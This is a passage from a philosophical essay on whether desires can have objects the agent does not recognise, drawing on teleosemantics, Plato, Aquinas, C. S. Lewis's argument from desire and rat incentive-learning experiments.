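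According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson holds that a state cannot be a desire for anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. On his theory, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case and displeasure in its seeming not to be. He appeals to creatures that can feel but cannot act, which might be people whose injuries have removed every disposition to act, or imaginary beings who never had one. They could conceivably still want whatever would please them, which is hard to explain if desires are essentially states that produce action.

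Strawson's theory allows some desires for objects the agent does not recognise. The jilted traveller was disposed to be delighted by the news that someone had jilted his former lover long before he heard it. On this theory, he already wanted it to be true, whatever he thought he wanted. The newborn may likewise be disposed to enjoy a taste she has never had. The theory excludes desires for things that could never seem to the agent to be present or absent, such as a vitamin that makes no difference to how any food tastes or how she feels after eating it.

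The function theorist replies that feelings are too similar to settle what desires are for. Griffin's doubt about Russell applies here too, since lacking a banana hardly feels different from lacking an apple. An adult's experience also includes thoughts and images of bananas, but then these distinguish the two desires, and we still need to know what makes the thoughts and images about bananas.

Carruthers gives another reason to doubt that an experience reveals its own content. He argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure represents adaptive value, though not "as such", because it carries information about adaptive value and carrying that information explains its role in decisions and learning. To the person who feels it, pleasure is just a quality that comes in degrees. If he is right, people have some conscious feelings whose content they could not discover by attending to those feelings.

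Carruthers, however, holds that a desire must be for something the agent represents. He takes a desire to be a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone deciding what to do envisages an outcome, her brain responds with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents the outcome. A newborn who cannot envisage being fed would have no desire to be fed in this sense.

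### Representing an object without recognising it

Much of the case against unrecognised objects depends on treating recognising something and representing it as the same ability. To recognise milk as what she wants, a baby would have to identify it when it came and connect it with her hunger, but on a theory like Millikan's, she can represent it just by having a state that her body uses in the right way. Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave. A young monkey that looks up when it hears the eagle call could be responding to a representation of eagles before it could tell an eagle from a stork. Similarly, a newborn's hunger could represent getting milk because the systems it controls, which turn her head and make her suck, have the function of getting milk into her.

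If that is right, a function theorist can accept that agents desire only what they represent and still say that the newborn wants milk. She can also accept Schroeder's theory and most of what the argument from beliefs requires. She has to reject Augustine's principle if he meant that the agent must know the object, and Brentano's if he meant that the object must appear to the agent.

This reply risks making representation too easy. When the body is short of water, a hormone makes the kidneys retain it. The hormone has the function of keeping water in the body, but nobody would say that it represents water, still less that it wants any. Millikan can exclude the hormone only by asking for more than a function, so she requires a mapping rule that pairs different representations with different situations. An adult's desires easily meet this requirement, since she can want her milk warm, or tomorrow,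 or in her coffee. A newborn's hunger seems to vary only in strength, so it may be closer to the hormone than to the adult's desire. If so, the problem is that her hunger has so few uses, rather than that she fails to recognise milk. An older baby who stops crying when she sees the bottle, and starts again when someone takes it away, is already using her hunger in a way that the hormone cannot be used.

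## The view that people desire a good they do not recognise

A newborn may fail to recognise what she wants because she can represent so little. Adults can think about almost anything, but a long tradition in philosophy and theology holds that they too misjudge what they want. On this view, people who pursue money, power or love really want some further good that they have not identified, and what they pursue is at best a poor substitute for it.

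### Plato's lovers and his tyrant

In Plato's *Symposium*, the playwright Aristophanes gives a speech about love. He tells a story in which human beings were once round, with four arms, four legs and two faces, until Zeus cut them in half. Each half has been looking for the other ever since. Couples who find each other spend their whole lives together and still cannot say what they want from one another. Aristophanes doubts that it is just sex. If the god Hephaestus offered to weld them into one, they would accept at once, and would think that this was what they had wanted all along.

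The lovers recognise the object as soon as Hephaestus describes it, whereas Russell's jilted traveller learned what he wanted only when he got it. But people also eagerly accept attractive offers they had never thought of, so the couple's eager answer does not show whether Hephaestus has uncovered an old desire or given them a new one.

Socrates then reports what the priestess Diotima taught him. She denied that people love their other halves as such, since they will have their own hands and feet cut off if they think these are diseased. She said that everyone wants to possess the good for ever. Her argument shows that people will not keep what they think is bad for them, but it does not show that they want the good. For example, Nora wants tea, not freshness, even though she would refuse stale tea.

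In the *Gorgias*, Polus envies tyrants their power to kill or banish anyone they like. Socrates answers that tyrants do what seems best to them but not what they want. He argues that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing. A patient who swallows bitter medicine, for example, wants health. Likewise, a tyrant has a rival killed because he thinks it will make him better off. If it makes him worse off, he has not done what he wanted.

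Polus could fairly reply that the tyrant wanted his rival dead and the rival is now dead. Socrates goes too far in denying that people want the means they choose, but he can give up that denial and still hold that the tyrant did not get what he wanted the killing for. So far the tyrant recognises what he wants, because he knows that he wants to be better off and is wrong only about how. The harder claim is that he wants what is really good for him even if his own idea of a good life is one in which his rivals die. Socrates does not explain what makes this a desire for the real good rather than for what the tyrant thinks is good.

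### Aquinas on appetite with and without awareness

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, explained how people can desire a good they do not recognise by distinguishing kinds of appetite, his term for any tendency towards an end. Some appetites depend on the creature's awareness of an object, such as those aroused when a dog smells meat or a person thinks of a holiday. Others, called natural appetites, belong to a thing simply because of the kind of thing it is, as a stone has a tendency to fall. Although the stone is aware of nothing, Aquinas held that its tendency still depends on God's awareness, just as an arrow flies towards a target that only the archer sees.

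Aquinas's account of natural appetite is close to a function-based theory, with a designer in place of natural selection. On this account, a newborn's hunger could be directed at milk as an arrow is directed at its target. But the category of natural appetite is too wide to settle whether she *wants* milk, because Aquinas also includes the appetites of stones, which want nothing.

He did not treat the human desire for happiness as a blind tendency of this sort. In a passage McPherson quotes in *Deep desires*, he accepts that people must have some natural knowledge of whatever they naturally desire. Since God is their happiness, they know God "in a general and confused way". But this is not the same as knowing that God exists, just as someone can know that a person is approaching without knowing that it is Peter, even if it is. Many people think that happiness consists in riches, and others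 that it consists in pleasure.

Bonaventure, a contemporary of Aquinas, thought that this natural desire shows an implicit knowledge of God, which people can make explicit by reflection. Williams, in *C.S. Lewis as a Central Figure in Formulating the Theistic Argument*, describes the disagreement and quotes the historian F. C. Copleston, who thought that Aquinas could partly agree, because once we know that God exists and that possessing him is happiness, we can interpret the desire for happiness as a desire for God. On Copleston's reading, this interpretation depends on knowing that God exists, so it can't be a reason to believe that he does.

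McPherson finds it strange to say that someone desires a thing without recognising that she does, and gives the example of a man who wants a spouse but has not yet met the woman he will marry. His desire has a general object, which a particular woman may turn out to fit. If he later marries Anna, we can say that Anna was what he was looking for, but it would be odd to say that he wanted Anna ten years before he met her. The claim that everyone who desires happiness desires God seems to have the same ambiguity. It may mean that God would fulfil the desire, or that the desire was already for God.

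Talbot Brewer, whom McPherson also discusses, tries to close this gap in the case of Augustine, who pursued sex, public honour and friendship before his conversion. Brewer suggests that these desires contained a picture of their objects as deeply and permanently satisfying. On this view, God was their real object, because God matched the picture and the things Augustine pursued did not. This gives Augustine's desires more direction than a wish to feel better, but it works only if something matches the picture. McPherson admits that our deepest desire may be for something that does not exist.

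McPherson also doubts that the desire for God or for happiness is inborn. He writes that it is not strange to think of a newborn wanting food or rest, but that wanting God requires the concept of God, and wanting happiness the concept of happiness. A function theorist who thinks that a newborn can want milk without a concept of milk would question this contrast, but she would still have to explain how an inborn state could be a desire for God in particular.

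### Lewis's longing

C. S. Lewis, the Narnia author and popular defender of Christianity, described a longing he called Joy. *The Argument from Desire* (Holyer 1988) summarises it as an intense, unsatisfied desire that is more desirable than any satisfaction, combined with a sense of separation from its object. Music, landscapes and books could set it off. In a 1941 sermon, quoted by The Marginalian (2022), Lewis said that people take revenge on this desire by calling it names like "Nostalgia and Romanticism and Adolescence".

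Lewis looked for the object by elimination, trying whatever seemed to arouse the longing and finding that none of it was enough. He also mistakenly thought he wanted the experience of longing itself. Reading the philosopher Samuel Alexander convinced him that desires are for something outside the mind. Holyer stresses that Joy, as Lewis describes it, is in no obvious sense a desire for God.

Russell would have approved of the method, since he also thought that people discover what they want by finding out what calms them. But the jilted traveller did eventually become calm, and Lewis reports nothing on earth that calmed the longing he calls Joy. Elimination may show that the longing was not for music, but it cannot show that the longing was for something beyond the world, because perhaps nothing would end it.

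John Beversluis, Lewis's best-known critic, questioned even the elimination of objects that fail to satisfy. Sam is hungry again four hours after breakfast, but that does not prove that he had not wanted food. Beversluis saw no more reason to conclude that someone did not want poetry because it failed to satisfy her fully. Holyer answers that timing matters. If Sam wants to eat again an hour after a normal breakfast, we have some reason to think he wants something other than food. Lovell (2003), in *Philosophical Themes from C.S. Lewis*, adds that a person may feel unsatisfied because she does not know that she has succeeded, as when someone has passed an exam but not heard the result. If she knows she has passed and still feels a lack, she wants something else.

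This is right but incomplete. A woman who still feels a lack after passing may have wanted to pass, got what she wanted, and wanted something more as well. Lewis could have wanted the music in the same way. The repeated disappointments would then reveal a series of ordinary desires, or a wish for a life that was satisfying as a whole, rather than one desire with a hidden object. Holyer considers a version of this objection and replies that careful attention to Joy shows it is not a wish for the sum of other satisfactions. But his reply relies on first-person experience, which people are bad at interpreting if the tradition is correct.

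### The argument that natural desires have real objects

Lewis wrote in *Mere Christianity* that babies feel hunger and food exists, and that ducklings want to swim and water exists. He reasoned that if he found in himself a desire that no experience in this world could satisfy, the most probable explanation was that he was made for another world. Scholars dispute how much weight he put on this. Smilde (2014), in *Horrid Red Herrings*, supports abandoning the idea that Lewis explicitly argued from natural desire to God, and Christian Research Institute's *Made for Another World* notes that Lewis did not think this longing led directly to his conversion.

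Others have made the argument explicit. Peter Kreeft, whose version Dangerous Idea (2010) reproduces, argues that every natural, innate desire corresponds to some real object that can satisfy it, and that people have a desire that nothing on earth can satisfy. He concludes that there must be something beyond the earth that can satisfy it, and that this is what people call God.

Beversluis asked how anyone could know that *every* natural desire has a real object before knowing that the desire in question does. Lovell replies that this objection would count against all valid arguments, but the reply seems too hasty, because Beversluis is asking what evidence supports the generalisation. We know that hunger has an object because we have found food, not because we have examined hunger.

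Holyer concedes that the deductive version of the argument fails and defends an inductive one. Most types of natural desire have a type of object that satisfies them, so Joy probably does too. A man starving on a raft is not a counterexample, because food exists even if he never gets any. Holyer accepts that a desire for perfection or immortality might be an exception, and that exceptions would weaken the argument without destroying it.

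The sample of desires is a bigger problem for the argument than the exceptions. Hunger, thirst and sexual desire exist because satisfying them helped animals to survive and reproduce, which could not have happened without food, water and mates. This explains why these desires have objects, but it doesn't suggest that every widespread longing has one. Lovell, who defends the argument, sets out this objection himself. Selection would usually eliminate desires for things that animals cannot get, since a fruitless search wastes energy. But if a desire for God helped people survive in some other way, it could spread whether or not God existed. Lovell replies that an undecided person need not regard evolution as the whole story. That is true, but such a person still has to ask whether Joy, like hunger, could have arisen only if its object existed.

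Lovell also offers a version of the argument that does not depend on the generalisation. He argues that human life would be absurd if people had a central, natural desire that the world could never satisfy, and that since human life is not absurd, something can satisfy the desire. He gives no argument that life is not absurd, and Williams treats this as a belief that needs no further support. The argument will not reassure the many people who doubt that God exists and worry that life may be absurd in this way.

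Even if the argument from desire succeeded, it would leave the object of the desire largely unidentified. Lovell concedes that his evidence supports only a desire for something beyond the physical world. The Catholic Education Resource Center's *The Argument from Desire* favours the argument but accepts that it proves "an unknown X", and that we know only the direction of this X.

### Longing as evidence

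A more modest approach is to ask whether the longing is easier to explain if God exists. Williams quotes a calculation by Victor Reppert, who suggests a probability of 0.9 that people would have such a longing if God exists, and 0.7 if we do not know whether he does. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that God exists, learning of the longing raises that probability to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.643. These figures imply a probability of 0.5 that people would have the longing if God does not exist. Someone who thinks the longing is equally likely whether or not God exists has no reason to change her estimate.

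Much therefore depends on the alternative explanations. Gregory Bassham, who has debated the argument with Williams, summarises one from Erik Wielenberg. Early humans with a chronic, ill-defined restlessness may have outcompeted contented ones, and the vagueness of the longing may have led them to pursue sex, power and adventure, which helped them reproduce. Williams objects that restless people might equally have done worse, that Wielenberg deals with only two features of Joy, and that he doesn't explain how the longing first appeared. The first two objections are fair, since nobody has tested the proposal. The third would count against evolutionary explanations of almost anything, because selection only preserves variations that have already appeared.

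Buras and Cantrell (2018), in *C. S. Lewis' Argument from Nostalgia*, argue from desire to the possibility of God's existence, not directly to his existence. According to Williams's summary, they hold that people desire complete happiness, that complete happiness requires God, and that a desire with no apparent defect is some indication that its object is possible. So we have some reason to think that God's existence is possible. They intend this conclusion as a premise for the modal ontological argument. In that argument, God is a being who would exist in every possible situation if he existed in any, so if his existence is possible, he exists.

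The restriction to desires without apparent defects is meant to exclude wishes like squaring the circle. But people wanted to square the circle for some two thousand years before anyone proved it impossible, and the desire did not seem defective to them. Another difficulty is that some people want the opposite, such as Thomas Nagel, who has written that he hopes there is no God. If his hope has no obvious defect, it is some indication that God's non-existence is possible, and by the same definition God would then not exist. Buras and Cantrell would have to find a fault in Nagel's hope that they do not find in the desire for complete happiness.

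### Perlmutter on one desire as a form of another

None of these arguments explains what would make a longing be for something the person has not identified. Perlmutter's 2019 account addresses this with two conditions. One desire is a form of a second if the agent has the first because she takes getting its object to be a way of getting the object of the second. It is an *appropriate* form if getting the first object really is a way of getting the second.

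Augustine's early life fits these conditions well. If he wanted public honour because he thought it would bring lasting fulfilment, his desire for honour was a form of his desire for fulfilment. It was an inappropriate form, since honour did not bring fulfilment. A desire for God would be an appropriate form if communion with God would bring fulfilment. Similarly, the tyrant's wish to kill his rival is a form of his wish to be better off, and on Socrates's view an inappropriate one.

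The agent need not be conscious of taking one thing to be a way of gaining another, so the account can cover people who would sincerely deny the connection. But it still depends on how they take things, not on the function of their desires. Neither condition refers to selection, learning or a designer. The account does not cover a newborn who cannot take anything to be a way of gaining something else.

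Unconscious taking is hard to establish. Dretske could point to the man at the vending machine, who stops wanting coins when he learns that the machine is broken. A similar test might work for Augustine, if he had lost interest in honour when he learned that it would not fulfil him. But people often keep wanting a thing after such a discovery, and it is then unclear whether they never took it to be fulfilling or have merely acquired a habit. The account also assumes that the underlying desire already has an object. It can explain how wanting honour is a way of wanting fulfilment, but it leaves open why the underlying desire is for fulfilment and whether it was for God before Augustine thought of God.

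### Saemi on aiming at the good

Philosophers who hold that everyone wants what they see as good must explain how animals and babies can want things, since they presumably have no concept of goodness. Saemi answers that if an attitude has the function of producing good, it aims at the good, even in an agent who lacks the concept. A familiar comparison is with belief, which many philosophers say aims at truth. A toddler can believe that the cat is outside without having any concept of truth, and her belief is still mistaken if the cat is in the kitchen.

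On this account, the newborn's hunger can aim at her good without meeting Brentano's requirement that it present something to her as good. The account also suggests an answer to the question Socrates left open. The tyrant's desires may aim at what is really good for him, whatever he thinks a good life is like, because their function is to produce it.

It is hard to show that desires have this function. Natural selection preserves traits that helped ancestors leave descendants, and these traits are often, but not always, good for the individual. A male who fights rivals for mates may leave more offspring but die young. If his aggression has the function of producing offspring, it does not follow that it aims at his good. Saemi therefore needs either to argue that biological benefit is a kind of good, which may work for hunger but hardly for the tyrant, or to find a source of function other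 than selection.

### What function would give the longing its object

Suppose that Lewis's Joy is a desire for union with God because its function is to bring that union about. On a theory like Millikan's, this would be true most directly if earlier longings of this kind had united people with God, and if that helped explain why people still have them. If the longing instead spread because it made people more adventurous, or more loyal to others who shared their religion, it would have a different function. Since people can be united with God only if God exists, nobody could establish the required history without first establishing the conclusion of the argument from desire.

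If the union comes only after death, it is even harder for selection to favour a trait because it leads to that union. A trait cannot spread because of what happens to its bearers in another world, unless that somehow affects the descendants they leave in this one.

A derived function would not require anyone to have been united with God in the past. A woman who has the idea of God can want to be with God, just as someone can want to climb Everest backwards when nobody has done it. The systems that form her desires may owe their functions to other kinds of success. This seems a good account of explicit religious desires, including those of people who do not believe. Lovell quotes Russell's confession that "something in one seems obstinately to belong to God". But a desire that gets its object this way gives no assurance that the object exists. It also depends on an idea of God, and Lewis's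 longing was supposed to be for God before he had connected it with God.

A designer could fill both gaps. If God made people restless so that they would look for him, as Alvin Plantinga suggests he may have, the longing could have that function from the start, in people with no idea of God and before it had ever succeeded. But we can attribute this function to the longing only if we already accept that a designer intended it.

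Reppert avoids this circle by treating the designer as a hypothesis that might explain the longing. His evidence then has to be something that believers and unbelievers can both observe, such as a recurrent dissatisfaction that nothing seems to cure. Describing this dissatisfaction as a longing for God, or even for something beyond the world, would assume the hypothesis it is meant to support.

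## Which of a desire's many effects is its object

It is hard to show that religious longing has any function, whereas the desire for sweet food seems to have too many. Suppose Ella wants something sweet and sees a ripe fig. She reaches for it, puts it in her mouth and tastes its sweetness. After she swallows it, its sugar enters her body and gives her energy. Such energy helped her ancestors to survive and so to have children. On a function-based theory, her desire is for whatever effect it has the function of producing, but every effect in this chain helps to explain why people still want sweet food.

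### Why selection alone does not choose

A theory of content is indeterminate when it fails to select one content from several that fit the facts equally well. In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, a translation of his 1998 article, Papineau borrows an example of this problem from Neander. An imaginary mountain antelope has a trait that alters its haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood. The trait increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it live on higher ground, where it finds plenty of food and so has more offspring. Any of these effects could be what the trait is for.

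Fodor blamed this kind of problem on the fact that natural selection works the same way however we describe things. Papineau thinks this is wrong, since biologists ask *why* a trait helped and can ignore descriptions irrelevant to the answer. All the sweet food that helped Ella's distant ancestors was eaten before 1800, but nobody would say her desire is for food eaten before 1800, because the date made no difference. But taste, sugar and energy all did make a difference, so we can't rule out any of them this way.

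We can also describe the food itself in more than one way. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature called Democritus, whose brain has a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes him eat it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him. Martínez shows that the mechanism makes the same contribution to fitness whether we describe it as detecting peaches or as detecting orange round things. He is discussing detection, but the same arithmetic applies to desire. Suppose one of Ella's ancestors ate 100 sweet things, of which 90 contained sugar and brought one unit of benefit each, while the other 10 brought none. If the desire was for sugar, it succeeded 90 times with an average benefit of 1, and if it was for sweetness, it succeeded 100 times with an average benefit of 0.9. The total is 90 either way, so we cannot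 use the total benefit to decide which description is right.

A theory therefore has to specify which effect in the chain is the desire's object, and whether Ella wants something sweet or something with sugar in it. The second question matters for artificially sweetened drinks, which taste sweet but contain no sugar and provide almost no energy.

A desire's earlier effects matter to selection only because they lead to the last one, reproduction. If that made reproduction the desire's object, every desire that natural selection has shaped would have the same object, since drinking, keeping warm and running away from bears also matter only because they lead to reproduction. We could no longer explain why a thirsty person goes to the tap and a cold one to the fire by saying that they want different things. Nor could a fig satisfy Ella's desire unless it helped her to have children, which it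 will not do if she is seventy. On Papineau's theory, beliefs would be affected too, because he explains what makes a belief true by what would satisfy the desires it serves. Ella's belief that there are figs in the bowl would be true only if going to the bowl would help her to reproduce.

### Papineau's specific functions

Papineau excludes effects at both ends of the chain. He excludes the early ones because they depend on what the person believes. If Ella thought the only sweet thing in the house was a jar of honey in the next room, the same desire would make her walk there instead of reaching for the bowl. Reaching is therefore an effect of the desire together with one particular belief. The object of the desire itself has to be a result it is supposed to produce whichever beliefs it combines with.

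Papineau uses Neander's idea of a specific function to exclude the late effects. Digestion, health and reproduction are also functions of a desire for food, but the desire shares them with other parts of the body, as the heart shares the delivery of oxygen with the lungs. He argues that the desire has performed its specific function once it gets food into the stomach, and that what happens next depends on the digestive system. If Ella's body cannot absorb sugar from the fig, something other than her desire has malfunctioned.

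The object need not come in the middle of the chain. Papineau imagines creatures he calls "super-brains", whose only aim is to reproduce, so the specific job of their psychology is to secure reproduction. If a super-brain eats a fig without realising that its stomach is diseased, and gains nothing, Papineau says that its psychology is partly at fault, because it wrongly assumed that its stomach was working. Ella's desire for a fig involves no such calculation.

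Papineau works this out for the desire for food in general. Applied to Ella, his reasoning suggests that she desires to get sweet, sugary food into her stomach. The taste seems to be ruled out because it depends on her tongue. If she has scalded her tongue and cannot taste the fig, her desire has not failed, and the sugar will still reach her blood. The sweetened drink would then leave her desire unsatisfied, even if she enjoyed it and asked for nothing more. Papineau holds that biological functions are always advantageous effects, and swallowing something sweet without sugar in it brought her ancestors no advantage.

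But the test for specific functions threatens to exclude too much. If Ella's arm is paralysed, she won't get the fig, and that isn't because of her desire either. Strictly, hardly any effect outside her brain depends on the desire alone. Papineau avoids this problem by asking what the whole psychological system that the desire sets to work is supposed to achieve when the beliefs involved are true. But then he has to say where this system ends. In 2016 he argued that the function of a frog's prey-catching system is to catch an insect, not to get it into the stomach, because the swallowing mechanism might fail. By the same reasoning, the object of Ella's desire would be getting the fig into her mouth, or even just into her hand.

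He can reply that a desire appears as a separate part only when we analyse the system for getting food, not when we analyse digestion. This is a good reason to exclude energy and everything after it, but it does not settle exactly where getting food ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether specific functions fully remove the indeterminacy.

### The effect that makes sense of her choices

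Papineau's first step depends on the fact that the same desire can lead to different actions when a person's beliefs differ. We could take this further and identify the object of Ella's desire with whatever result she chooses her actions to achieve. Suppose she learns that the drink has no sugar. If she still chooses it over a tasteless sugar capsule, she seems to want the taste. If she is about to run a race and puts the drink back, she seems to want sugar, or the energy it provides. Papineau's point about people who keep eating chocolate after learning that it only makes them fat relies on a similar test.

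By this test, the drink satisfies someone who wants the taste, but it does not satisfy the runner. This verdict is much closer to what people ordinarily say about diet drinks than the one from specific functions. But the test relies on the contents of people's beliefs, such as the belief that the drink has no sugar in it. Papineau cannot assume those contents when explaining desire, because he explains the contents of beliefs in terms of desires. The test also gives no clear answer for a small child who loves figs and has never heard of sugar. We could tell her about sugar and see what she chose, but this might give her a new desire instead of revealing the old one.

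Papineau could accept both verdicts by saying they concern different desires. He thinks learning can give desires purposes of their own, and he includes Coca-Cola among the results people have come to want. Someone who has drunk diet cola for years may have both a learned desire that the cola satisfies and an inherited desire for sugary food that it does not. This explanation is plausible for her, but less so for someone who drinks her first diet cola today and says it is exactly what she wanted.

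### The effect that can teach her something

On Dretske's account, a desire's object is the result that strengthens the behaviour leading to it. This excludes effects at the end of the causal chain. Ella can learn to go back to the fig tree because the figs taste sweet, but not because they will help her to have grandchildren in forty years. An effect must register in her brain fairly soon to change what she does next.

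Taste does this almost at once. Carruthers also mentions reward signals about sugar that travel from the gut to the brain, so taste may not be the only effect that can do it. The sweetened drink satisfies Ella's desire if taste drives the learning, but not if the gut signals do. If both do, her desire may be for both results, and the drink provides only one of them. An experimenter could test this by giving animals sweet drinks without sugar, or sugar by tube so that they don't taste it, and observing which makes them repeat what they did. The answer might differ between species, and a theory that ties desire to learning should accept that.

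Still, an animal does not always want what it can learn from. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau says he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. He thinks reinforcement is a relatively primitive way of producing behaviour, and that creatures who can work out how to get what they want do not need every success to strengthen the means they used. If learning determines a desire's object, it is also hard to explain how a good imitation could fail to satisfy the desire. If Ella's desire is for whatever her brain registers as sweet, a perfect sweetener will satisfy it, even if she wanted the honey her grandmother used to make.

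### Martínez's property clusters

Martínez thinks the content of a simple state should include all the properties that detection and benefit suggest, along with the explanation of why they go together. In his view, philosophers went wrong in trying to choose just one of these properties.

His example is again Democritus. Democritus's mechanism can detect whether something is orange and round, and he benefits if it is nutritious. The mechanism spread because these properties regularly occurred together, which they did because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. Martínez then adds the other properties this process keeps together, such as a certain flavour and a certain kind of DNA. The result is what Richard Boyd called a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that some underlying process keeps together, though not without exceptions. The English name for this cluster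 is "peach". If someone shows Democritus a cardboard orange, his mechanism switches on and misrepresents it as a peach.

Some processes keep far too much together. If the whole Earth were a self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis holds, it would keep peaches together with the iron in the Earth's core. Martínez therefore chooses the process that keeps together the smallest set of properties, meaning one contained in every rival process's set. He admits that such a set may not always exist, and that those cases would require a refinement.

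Millikan seems simply to choose the useful property, but Martínez has a reason not to. She replied to Neander that a signal cannot represent what the senses receive no information about, such as whether the female that a male hoverfly sees is fertile. Martínez disagrees. If one in ten passing objects is a female, and nine in ten females are fertile, the chance that a passing object is a fertile female is 9 per cent. If the male's signal occurs only when the object is a female, the chance rises to 90 per cent, even though he cannot tell fertile females from infertile ones. By the same reasoning, a sweet taste can carry information that a fruit is both sugary and free of poison, so we would still need a reason not to say that Ella wants sugar-without-poison.

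Martínez limits his proposal to simple, innate states that indicate how things are, and says that the content of a human belief must depend on something more complicated. If we extend the proposal to Ella's desire, we have to ask why sweetness and energy went together in the food her ancestors ate. One answer is that plants produce fruit that ripens, in which case her desire would be for ripe fruit. But honey is also sweet and nourishing, so a better answer may be that the same sugar molecules both stimulate the tongue and provide energy. Her desire would then be for sugar, and the sweetened drink would not satisfy it, just as a cardboard orange would not feed Democritus.

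This is a good way of choosing between "sweet" and "sugary", because it explains why both seemed right. It does much less to settle how far along the chain the object lies, because tasting, swallowing and digesting happen one after another, whereas being orange, round and nutritious are all properties of one peach. Even if Ella wants sugar, she could want to taste it, to swallow it or to have its energy. If we included the whole sequence in the content, her desire would be unsatisfied whenever she had a stomach upset, which is the result that Papineau's specific functions were meant to avoid.

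### Whether the indeterminacy matters

If an insect drinks whenever something sweet touches its feet, we could say that it wants sweetness, sugar, or food, and it is hard to see what we would get wrong by choosing any one of these. The insect has no beliefs about where sugar is and never chooses between sugar and a substitute, so it behaves the same way whichever description we use. Bergman (2021) accepts this kind of indeterminacy in simple creatures but does not expect it in people.

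Papineau took a similar view of the frog in 1998, and rejected the argument that a theory should explain simple animals before people. If definite content requires beliefs and desires, a frog may have biological functions without having definite content. Elsewhere Papineau calls it a moot point whether systems without beliefs and desires represent anything, although he does not want to stop biologists from talking about "chemical messengers".

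It is much harder to accept that there is no fact about what people want. Someone who wants chocolate does not want just anything brown and soft, and may well refuse other food. If Ella orders a cola and the waiter brings a diet one, she cares which she meant and can send it back. On Papineau's theory, if her desires had no definite objects, her beliefs would have no definite truth conditions either.

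But the contrast between people and simple animals shows only that we need definite contents for human desires, not that the theory provides them. Papineau's way of providing them relies on specific functions, which do not seem to require beliefs or desires. As he later noticed, this affects his earlier argument that the frog's signal was indeterminate because it belonged equally to systems for catching, swallowing and digesting prey. He now says that the signal belongs to the catching system, because we find it only when we divide that system into its parts, and that it therefore represents a flying insect. If this works for the frog, the frog's lack of beliefs was never the main problem, and if it doesn't, we need another reason to think that it works for Ella.

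Her other thoughts may help settle whether she desires sugar or sweetness. She can think that sugar dissolves in tea, that her brother is allergic to figs, or that lemons are not sweet. If she uses the same idea of sugar in her desire and in these thoughts, its interpretation has to fit all of them, and one that confuses sugar with sweetness will get some of them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Papineau could appeal to recombined ideas to explain novel desires, such as John's desire to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. But on Papineau's theory, ideas must first get their contents from basic desires and the beliefs that serve them, so some indeterminacy in those desires could remain in everything built from them.

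Perhaps a little indeterminacy is harmless in people too. Before artificial sweeteners existed, a man who wanted something sweet rarely had reason to ask whether he wanted the taste or the sugar, and there may have been no answer. That would be less worrying than having no answer to whether he wanted figs or grandchildren, because we could still explain nearly everything he did. But it would mean that someone with sophisticated beliefs can still have a desire whose object is not perfectly definite.

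### Familiar objects and hidden ones

The further along the chain the object lies, the more easily an agent could fail to recognise it. If Ella wants the taste of sweetness, which she knows, she will usually know when she has got it, and she would be right to think that a diet cola had fulfilled her desire. If she wants sugary food, she will still recognise figs and honey, but she may wrongly think that a diet cola has given her what she wanted. If the object is sugar in her blood, she might never identify it. People ate sweet things for thousands of years without knowing that their blood contained sugar.

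Taking later effects as the objects of desires therefore makes unrecognised objects much more common. At the extreme, a fly that has no idea of offspring would want offspring whenever it drank. We would learn very little about the fly from this, since the desires of every other animal would have the same hidden object. Papineau's account leaves room for a more ordinary kind of ignorance, in which someone knows roughly what she wants and mistakes a substitute for it. People usually seem to know what they want, but that alone is not a reason to choose an early effect. A defender of a later object could say that people know its usual signs, as they could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of.

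Even an early effect of a desire is familiar only to someone who has encountered it before. A newborn has never tasted milk, so even if her hunger is a desire only for its slightly sweet taste, she cannot recognise the object of that desire before her first feed.

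## What animals and people want before they know what will satisfy them

A newborn can't tell us what she wants before her first feed, but experimenters can put an adult rat in a similar position. They can make it short of salt for the first time, or make it thirsty when it has only tasted a certain drink while hungry, and see whether it seeks what it needs.

### Why a thirsty rat may not work for a drink

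Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a need often does not lead an animal to seek what would satisfy it until the animal has consumed that thing while in need. In a classic experiment, which the blog post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes, hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats could learn nothing new from using them. Sugar water would have relieved their thirst, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats had been given the pellets and the sugar water beforehand, in sessions without a lever or chain. Those that had been thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, and those that had been hungry did not.

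A rat has to consume something while in a certain state, such as thirst, before that state changes how hard the rat works to get the thing. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992, with one exception. His rats had to press a lever to get access to a food tray and then open the tray's flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go on to open the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this. In 1995, however, the experimenters studied the effect more systematically and found that incentive learning affected actions just before the food only slightly, and earlier actions more.

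Dickinson had a similar experience himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the melons, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

The finding about thirst does not hold for every drink. Shipley and Colwill (1996) used weaker sugar water, and thirst made their rats work for it straight away. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with weak sugar water, and suggested that it tastes to a rat much like plain water, which these rats had often drunk when thirsty. So a rat may already have had the relevant experience without the experimenters realising it.

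Theories of desire disagree about whether a thirsty rat wants sugar water if it has never drunk any while thirsty. Dretske's definition implies that it does, because sugar water would reinforce whatever behaviour brought it. Russell would agree, because the drink would quiet the rat. Papineau could say that thirst has the purpose of getting water into the animal, which sugar water would do. But if wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it, the rat does not yet want sugar water, because thirst does not make it press a lever that it has learned brings sugar water.

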